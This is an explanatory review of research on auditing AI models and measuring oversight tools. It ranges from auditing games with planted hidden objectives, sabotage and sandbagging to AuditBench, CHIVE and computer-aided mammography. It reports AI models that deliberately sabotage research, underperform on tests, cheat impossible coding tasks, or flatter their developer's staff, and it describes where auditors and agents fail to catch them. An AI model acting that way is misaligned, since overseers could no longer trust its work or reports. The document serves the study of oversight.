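The game was not a randomised test of whether giving auditors the training data helps. Only one team worked without the data, and the teams also differed in their members and in their access to the model. If one of four equally good teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, since a real model's training data may not include a few documents that explain everything. The game also couldn't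 measure false alarms, because it had no clean model and the teams knew that something was wrong with the target.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They gave the model a sentence about AI models with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led them to the documents about reward models. Anthropic then searched the training documents for text with a similar meaning to that sentence, and this simpler method worked just as well.

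The sparse autoencoder did better when the starting point was an omelette recipe to which the target had added chocolate. Searching the data with the recipe turned up only other recipes, while the features active on the recipe included some about errors in reward models. Anthropic concludes that its work doesn't yet show whether such tools help auditors in practice.

### Five models in two hours

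*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game with five models. Three sabotaged Anthropic's work without trying to hide it, and two were benign. An automated agent, Anthropic's internal version of Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations, along with scores and a summary report for each model. The auditor, Samuel Bowman, was one of the researchers and does similar work in Anthropic's real audits. He classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed.

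Someone who flipped a coin for each of the five models would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. Someone who knew that exactly three were saboteurs would have a 1 in 10 chance, because there are ten ways to pick three models from five. Only the 1 in 32 chance meets the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance.

Bowman's stated confidence suggests that he didn't know how many saboteurs there were. He was more than 97 percent sure about each saboteur. If he had known that there were exactly three, his estimates for the other two models should have added up to at most 9 percent. Treutlein and colleagues report only that he put each of those two below 50 percent and saw warning signs that he would have followed up in a real audit, which sounds like more doubt than 9 percent. This evidence is indirect, so 1 in 10 is the more cautious figure.

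Even if luck played no part, five models are too few to estimate an auditor's accuracy. An auditor who catches only half of such saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight, and one who wrongly flags 30 percent of benign models would still clear both benign models about half the time.

The game also can't show how much the agent helped, because nobody audited the models without it. Bowman might have found the sabotage just by chatting with the models, and someone with less experience might have missed it even with the agent's transcripts. The game does show what a person added to the agent's work. Someone who relied on the agent's report alone would have caught only the most blatant saboteur. For the other two, summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report left this evidence out, and the models' average scores were no worse than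 those of the benign models. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

The choice of benign models affected this result. The two used here misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases, so the saboteurs stood out less. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have been identifiable from the scores alone, and the agent would have seemed to need no human help.

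Experts did much worse in a game with less obvious flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) describes five models, three of them benign and two that deliberately underperformed in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Models of either kind could also have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to distract the auditors. The auditors had 160 hours of working time in the first phase and 80 in the second. At one point they were wrong about at least four of the five models. They were more than 90 percent confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging, and gave one of the real sandbaggers only a 25 percent chance of doing so.

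*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) did compare auditing with and without a tool, though on a different task. In the study, 71 people tried to provoke failures in a shopping chatbot, both alone and with AI agents that suggested what to try, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The average success rate of these attempts rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent with the agents, but many participants accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with few changes. The study didn't test the agents on their own, so it doesn't show whether they would have done as well without the people.

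### AuditBench

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them run far more audits than any human study could. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways to make 56 flawed models. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model well behind today's best. It investigated each flawed model 16 times with chat alone and 16 times with each of 12 tools, or 11,648 audits in total (13 setups × 56 models × 16 runs). It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and an AI classifier counted the audit as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

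| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Messages written in the user's role, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Answers with fixed opening words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

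The three best tools take the target out of its usual assistant role or force it to start an answer in an unusual way. The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results to the agent. Honesty steering alters the target's internal activity and is meant to make its answers more honest.

These success rates are hit rates, and they don't measure false alarms because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. A tool that would also lead the agent to accuse sound models is not penalised. Ten guesses also give the agent a chance to succeed by luck. If it submitted the same ten common flaws every time without looking at the model, and the list happened to cover four of the 14 behaviours, it would succeed 29 percent of the time. Every configuration had the same ten guesses, so the comparisons between tools are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

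The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. One planted behaviour was to defer to users even when they were wrong. The agent identified it in 41 of 64 audits with Petri's summaries and 17 with chat alone. Another was to withhold information from users who might harm animals. The agent identified this one in 37 audits with the summaries and 60 without them. A study that tested only the first behaviour would have found an uplift of 38 percentage points, and one that tested only the second would have found a loss of 36.

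How much the tools helped also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool's gains came mostly from half of the models. On the hardest quarter of the models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Knowing which of these groups a new model resembles would help people choose a tool for it, but Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows this yet.

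### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having an AI judge check whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. The same kind of failure occurs when a reviewer has a good heat map and still approves the X-ray model.

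In two-thirds of the audits that offered the text continuation tool without the helper, the agent never tried the tool. With the helper, the tool reliably exposed certain behaviours, but without the helper the agent identified them only about 15 percent of the time. The helper made such a difference because it does the repetitive work that the agent neglected.

Other tools distracted the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those audits, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries that were unrelated to the planted behaviours, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made the target confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

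The agent also failed to work out what the evidence meant. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

With other flaws, the agent followed up clues successfully. It found one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, because features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Through a tool that had this model write messages as a user, the agent saw it invent users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified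 the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

Some of these mistakes resemble human ones. In the bird classifier study, for example, experienced practitioners stuck to familiar heat maps. But a human auditor with a new tool would probably try it at least once. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve, so a tool that didn't help Haiku 4.5 might help a stronger agent.

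### Agents that do the auditor's job

An AI agent could replace a human auditor by auditing models itself, or it could stand in for people in experiments on oversight tools. An agent that is excellent at auditing may still be a poor stand-in for people in these experiments, because it may benefit from different tools than they do.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an agent on the game that the four human teams had played. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of its attempts, and in 42 percent when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and another agent combined their findings. Just four independent attempts would have a 43 percent chance of including a success (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43), so either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the combining agent often failed to recognise the right answer.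 Three of the four human teams succeeded, but four teams are too few for a precise comparison. The researchers had also used the same game to develop the agent, which may have inflated its results.

In two studies from 2026, people and newer AI models performed the same audits, deciding whether someone had deliberately corrupted a piece of AI research. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* (2026) used nine existing projects and gave people two hours for each audit. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used ten new projects, and its 25 human auditors completed 104 audits of up to 90 minutes each. In both studies, each case had a 50 percent chance of being corrupted. The table compares the human auditors with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the first study and Claude Fable 5.1 in the second.

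| | People with AI help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Existing projects: area under the ROC curve | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Existing projects: flaw located within five guesses | 54% | 53% |
| New projects: area under the ROC curve | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| New projects: flaws fully identified | 17% | 32% |

In both studies, the human auditors used AI assistants and received a ready-made AI audit, so the results don't show how well people audit without AI help. In the second study they could also run new experiments, which the AI auditors couldn't do. Fable 5.1 still did better, but the confidence intervals for its lead include zero. A single researcher produced all the corrupted projects, so another saboteur's work might have favoured the human auditors.

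Part of the AIs' lead in the ROC figures may come from consistency. In the study of existing projects, Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to be too suspicious and Claude Opus 4.6 too trusting, but each was consistently biased in one direction, while the human auditors differed from one another. If one auditor's 60 percent means the same as another's 40 percent, pooling their ratings lowers the area under the curve, even if each ranks the projects well. People located the flaws about as often as Gemini did, which fits this explanation. Consistency is still useful, because a company can correct for an auditor that is always too suspicious by raising the threshold for action.

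People and AIs also caught different flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the other models that Shenoy and colleagues tested, fully identified two of the 33 flaws that no human auditor had even partly identified. In the study of existing projects, Gemini found nearly all the logic errors in the code, while some human auditors said that AI models were worse at judging experimental design. Replacing people with AI could therefore change which flaws go undetected, even if the total stayed the same.

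Combining audits improved the scores of both human and AI auditors. Shenoy and colleagues gave half a point for a partly identified flaw, and individual human auditors averaged 21.9 percent. Taking the better of two people's results for each flaw raised the average to 33.9 percent. Combining two audit procedures raised Fable 5.1's score from 37.1 to 45.5 percent. These gains depend on someone being able to tell which of two conflicting diagnoses is right.

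### Agents that stand in for people in experiments

A person who has learned the answer to an auditing game can't play it again, but researchers can restart an agent with no memory of earlier audits. They can therefore have it audit the same model with and without a tool, without practice effects. They can also add a placebo tool or a group with extra time for little more than the cost of computing. If people had done the AuditBench audits at two hours each, the study would have needed more than 23,000 hours of work.

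But 16 audits by one agent are more like 16 attempts by the same person than audits by 16 different people. They give a precise estimate for that agent, with that model and those instructions, and small changes to the setup can alter the results. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test how readily coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, with scores from 1 to 10. For one pair of auditor and target, giving the auditor model records of the target's earlier test runs raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1. For another pair, giving the auditor a real code base lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The targets had not changed in either case. A short description of the earlier test alone had much of the same effect as the records. Slater and colleagues recommend careful pilot studies, and anyone using an agent to compare oversight tools should check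 that the results hold under more than one setup.

The agent's mistakes may also differ from people's. Bricken and colleagues found that their agent fixated on early ideas and sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't. They say this limits what agents can show about which tools would help human auditors. A tool that keeps notes might help such an agent a lot but a person only a little. Searching the training data, however, was important to the success of both the agent and the human teams in the hidden-objective game.

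Researchers have also used language models in place of human judges, as in the placebo test with electricity forecasts. But the debate experiments showed that what helps people may not help AI judges.

The most direct comparison of human and simulated participants comes from research on explanation tools. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested the screening method that Chen and Talwalkar later recommended, which replaces participants with simple programs. One task was to determine whether a model's training data contained a particular bug, the artificial spike at age 38 that Kaur and colleagues had shown to data scientists. Another was to determine whether increasing one input would increase the model's prediction. The researchers then gave both tasks to online workers, 20 for each type of explanation, who first practised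 on 15 examples and learned the right answers.

| Explanation | Data bug: program | Data bug: people | Changed input: program | Changed input: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67% | 65% | 41% |
| Generalised additive model | 100% | 64% | 64% | 46% |
| LIME | 76% | 48% | 100% | 69% |
| None | 67% | 41% | 60% | 49% |

The programs correctly identified which explanations would help people most. SHAP and the additive model helped with the data bug, and LIME helped with the changed input. Unlike the study of data scientists, this one also included a group without a tool, who saw only the model's predictions. People with SHAP recognised the bug more often than that group by 27 points. This difference probably overstates the benefit, because the group without explanations did worse than a coin flip.

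However, the programs were much more accurate than the people, and small differences between their scores meant little. With the changed input, the program did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse with it.

Rong and colleagues point out that such simulations leave out people's cognitive biases. In the experiments with New York flats, for example, a well-trained program could have ignored the pricing formula that misled people.

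## Do results with planted flaws hold for real ones?

A tool that helps people find planted flaws in a study may help less, or not at all, with real flaws outside it. Planted flaws can differ in kind from real ones. Flaws are also far more common in most studies than in real work, and participants know they are being tested.

### Natural behaviour with a known cause

The bugs that contractors inserted for the CriticGPT study were harder to find than bugs from ordinary work, and in AuditBench, how much a tool helped depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The kind of flaw therefore affects the results, but to study behaviour that nobody planted, researchers need another way to learn the right answer.

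*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to prompts from real conversations, and then edits the prompt to find what causes it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, was explaining some code and gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. The code called the function's two inputs "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused the mistake.

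An AI investigator typically tried 10 to 15 edits for each behaviour. An edit counted as mattering if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not mattering if it changed it by 15 points or less. The answer key is therefore based on measurements rather than the investigator's opinion. The researchers removed edits that changed several things at once or gave unstable results, which left 1,294 test items for Gemma.

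A second AI agent then read each conversation and estimated the probability that a given edit would matter. It worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words), or an activation oracle (which answers questions about them). All three kinds of tool had helped in auditing games. The table gives the area under the ROC curve with each of three models as the agent.

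| Agent | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any agent, and two made Gemini clearly worse, but the tools did change the agents' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus recognised 63 percent of the edits that mattered, down from 73 percent, and 81 percent of those that didn't, up from 74 percent. If we count "this edit matters" as a flag, the tool made Opus no better at telling which edits mattered (d′ went from 1.26 to 1.21) but more reluctant to say that one did (c rose from 0.02 to 0.27).

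Karvonen and colleagues think the tools did better in auditing games because of the traces that finetuning leaves. In a model trained to keep a secret word, for example, the word may be active even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the difficulty is knowing which part matters. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly linked the cause to the behaviour for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered.

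The tool could also mislead the agent using it. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The tool's descriptions kept mentioning famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the agent had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

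This is good evidence that success in an auditing game doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether the tools help people detect flaws. No people took part, and a person might use the same output differently. The agent also didn't have to detect anything, because CHIVE had already found the odd behaviour and proposed a cause. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong may benefit from a tool that suggests where to look. The experiment differs from auditing games in its task as well as in the origin of the behaviour, and either difference could explain the result. The effects of some edits may also be impossible to predict without trying them, so nobody knows how much room there was for improvement.

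Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools are much better at suggesting ideas. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named that cause within three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases is a small sample, but the test is a useful check on whether a tool adds anything beyond a good guess.

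The same method could supply material for a study with people. The model nearly always gives a wrong explanation for the original prompt about randomNum and a right one for the edited prompt. This provides a flawed item and a closely matched clean one, both written by the model itself.

### Missing what is rare

Detection studies often make about half of the items flawed, because that split gives the most information about hits and false alarms for a given amount of work. Real flaws can be much rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which 1.47 percent of clinical summaries by language models contained hallucinations and 3.45 percent had omissions. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women in breast screening.

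People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that study missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. The targets were equally visible in both conditions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

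People may miss rare targets because they get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly, or because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, a short study with alert participants will overstate how well people do in a long working day, even if flaws are equally common in both.

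The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to do so, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. People found more of the rare targets only when they were given bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.

An oversight tool could be more or less useful when flaws are rare. An AI critic might help most when reviewers have stopped expecting bugs, because its comments would make them look again. But if nearly all of its comments are false alarms, reviewers may learn to dismiss them, including the few that are right. A study in which half of the programs are flawed can't show which of these will happen.

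### What an alarm is worth

Even if people's hit and false alarm rates stayed the same at work, a program they flagged would be much less likely to be flawed than one flagged in a study. In the earlier scoring example, reviewers with an AI critic flagged 75 percent of flawed programs and 35 percent of clean ones. The table shows what would happen if they reviewed 10,000 programs at work.

| | Half are flawed | One in 100 is flawed |
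|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs flagged | 3,750 of 5,000 | 75 of 100 |
| Clean programs flagged | 1,750 of 5,000 | 3,465 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 68% | 2% |

In general, if p is the share of items that are flawed,

share of flags that are right = p × hit rate / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate]

The critic's benefit also depends on how common flaws are. Without it, the same reviewers flag 60 percent of flawed programs and 20 percent of clean ones. In a study with equal numbers of each, the critic adds one false alarm for every extra bug found. When one program in 100 is flawed, it adds 1,485 false alarms for 15 extra bugs, or 99 for each. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to resolve, reviewers spend more than 16 hours on false alarms for each extra bug.

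Reviewers would probably respond by flagging less. If they flagged only 5 percent of clean programs, with the same d′ of 1.06, they would catch 28 percent of the bugs, and still only about 5 percent of their flags would be right. They would need a false alarm rate below 0.8 percent and a d′ of about 3.1 to catch 75 percent of bugs and have half of their flags be right. Researchers can't fix this by choosing a different threshold, but they can at least report what their results would mean at a realistic flaw rate.

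### Software that marked mammograms

Breast screening offers an unusually good test of whether study results carry over to practice. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms, which marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to check. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported at the time that the software helped radiologists detect almost 88 out of 100 cancers, up from about 80.

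The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for a rival product, Second Look, shows how indirect such evidence could be. The manufacturer collected 377 mammograms that radiologists had judged normal or benign before the women's cancers were found. Three other radiologists reread them without the software, and in 177 cases at least one asked for further tests at the place where the cancer later appeared. The software marked 62.7 percent of those 177 missed cancers.

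The manufacturer estimated how many marks would have led to a diagnosis by assuming that a radiologist would act on a mark as often as the three radiologists had picked out that cancer without the mark. On that assumption, the software would reduce missed cancers by at least 26.2 percent. The FDA summary treats the estimate as conservative, because people might act more often on a spot the software had marked. But nobody had read these mammograms with the software, so the figure combines the software's accuracy with an assumption about people. The estimate also doesn't account for how radiologists would treat a correct mark after dismissing hundreds of wrong ones.

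In a second study, ten radiologists read 3,946 ordinary screening mammograms, first without the software's marks and then with them. The marks raised the share of women they sent for further tests from 16.6 to 17.2 percent. In the months before the study, the same radiologists had sent only 13.3 percent, a gap several times larger than the software's effect. The FDA summary describes this gap as a sign of how much readings vary. The radiologists may instead have been more cautious because they knew they were in a study, but the figures can't prove this because the patients may also have differed.

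*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* did measure people using such software. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them from patients with cancer, both with and without the software's marks. The table compares their results with two sets of records from American practice. The first covers seven facilities that introduced the software between 1998 and 2002. The second is from Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. d′ and c were calculated from the published rates.

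| Without → with software | Cancers flagged | Other mammograms flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader study | 32.2% → 42.1% | 16.9% → 23.9% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.71 → 0.45 |
| Seven facilities | 80.4% → 84.0% | 9.8% → 12.8% | 2.15 → 2.13 | 0.22 → 0.07 |
| Lehman and colleagues | 87.3% → 85.3% | 8.6% → 8.4% | 2.51 → 2.43 | 0.11 → 0.16 |

The reader study used cancers that earlier radiologists had missed, so its d′ is much lower than in practice. Within each row, though, the software hardly changed d′. In the reader study and at the seven facilities, it mainly made radiologists more willing to flag mammograms. At the facilities, the number of biopsies rose by about 20 percent, while the number of cancers found stayed at about 4.2 per 1,000 mammograms. The rise in the share of cancers flagged was not statistically significant, because only 156 women had cancer after the software was installed.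 A trial would have needed about 750,000 mammograms to measure that share well.

Researchers could have predicted this fairly well from the reader study. At a rate of four cancers per 1,000 women, its results imply about 176 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. Records from the seven facilities, combined with those of 36 others, gave an estimate of 157 extra recalls per extra cancer. The close agreement is partly luck, but the calculation takes a minute and would have shown that the software's benefit came with many false alarms.

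Lehman and colleagues had far more data, covering 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without the software. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways flagged 83.3 percent of cancers with it and 89.6 percent without it. The researchers urge caution about this comparison because it covers only some of the radiologists and nobody assigned the software at random. They cite a reader study in which radiologists were more likely to overlook a visible abnormality if the software had not marked it, which could explain a drop in the share of cancers flagged. By 2008, American radiologists were using the software for 74 percent of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

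Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic view of the software, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find one additional cancer. They also point out that early laboratory studies measured whether the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms. So some of the disappointment came from measuring the tool instead of the people using it, as well as from the difference between studies and practice.

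### Newer AI in breast screening

Modern AI has done better. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted mammograms into those needing one reader and those needing two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*). The false alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups, so d′ was about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women surfaced with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

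*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) adds that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and that the AI group needed 44 percent less reading. These are strong results from real patients at the natural cancer rate. But they reflect a whole way of organising screening, so the trial can't show how much the marks alone helped radiologists. The sorting itself may have helped, since a pile of high-risk mammograms contains more cancers and radiologists may search it more carefully.

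*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, and they recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. But they chose when to use the AI. If they tended to turn it on for images that already looked suspicious, it would seem to help them find more cancers than it did.

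An AI's accuracy may also change outside a study. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service. When researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, they had to reset its thresholds because the new images differed so much from the old ones.

### Seeding flaws into real work

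Researchers can narrow the gaps in frequency and awareness by hiding planted flaws in people's ordinary work. Airport security does this with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a gun or a bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which threats are artificial until after responding, and the machine records whether they noticed. A company could add programs with known bugs to its reviewers' queue and decide at random which programs come with an AI critic's comments.

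Because someone planted the flaws, results from a seeded test may not hold for real ones. Reusing real flaws that reviewers once missed would help, although reviewers might recognise a famous one.

Planted flaws can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. If one program in 100 has a real bug and the company adds bugs to four more, reviewers see flaws about five times as often. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) makes this point about cases with known answers that companies mix into data-labelling work. It also warns that people who see the same low rate of flaws may make the same mistakes, so a second opinion may help less than expected. To limit the distortion, a company could plant very few flaws and collect results over months.

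Seeding is better justified as a way to measure detection than as a way to improve it by keeping reviewers alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve detection over having two people check each image.

The main ethical risk is that a planted flaw gets past review and into use. If a reviewer approves a planted bug, an automatic check must stop the program from reaching customers, and someone outside the review team should keep a list of every planted flaw. In medicine, adding a false finding to a real patient's record could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, so planted cases should belong to fictitious patients. Even then, reviewing them takes time away from real patients. Reviewers should know that flaws are planted, but not when, and whether their employer will see individual results. People who expect punishment for a miss will flag more, which would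 again distort the measurement.

Where seeding is too risky, researchers can lower the flaw rate in an ordinary study, but participants then need much more time to review enough flawed programs. To include 25 flawed programs at a rate of one in 100, researchers need 2,500 programs, which would take one person more than 400 hours to review at ten minutes each. A rate of one in ten reduces this to about 42 hours, which several people could share. Researchers could also randomly assign participants to a high or low flaw rate, with or without the tool, to see whether the uplift depends on the rate.

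Longer studies can also reveal effects that a single session misses. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez describes, the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused the drop. But if people lose skill while using a tool, a one-day study will overstate its long-term benefit, and a later comparison with the same people working unaided will make the tool look better than it is.

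### Checking what nobody flagged

When no flaws have been planted, a company can check every flagged item to learn how many flags were right, but it doesn't know how many flaws reviewers missed. Mammography studies solve this by using cancer registries and counting a diagnosis within a year of a normal result as a miss. Bugs that customers report later are a rough equivalent for code, but many flaws in AI output will never be discovered unless someone looks for them.

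The usual solution is to have experts examine a random sample of the items that reviewers passed. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 AI answers and flag 500, of which 60 are actually flawed. Experts then examine 400 of the other 9,500 and find two more flaws. This suggests that reviewers missed about 48 flaws in total and caught about 56 percent of the flaws, their hit rate. Because the experts found only two flaws, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 91 percent. If they did ten times the work, examining 4,000 answers and finding 20 flaws, the range would narrow to between 45 and 67 percent.

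Experts can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from answers that seem risky, as long as they record each answer's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. They should sample answers from reviewers with and without the tool in the same way, without knowing which are which. Their count will still leave out any flaws they can't see, so it gives an upper estimate of the hit rate.
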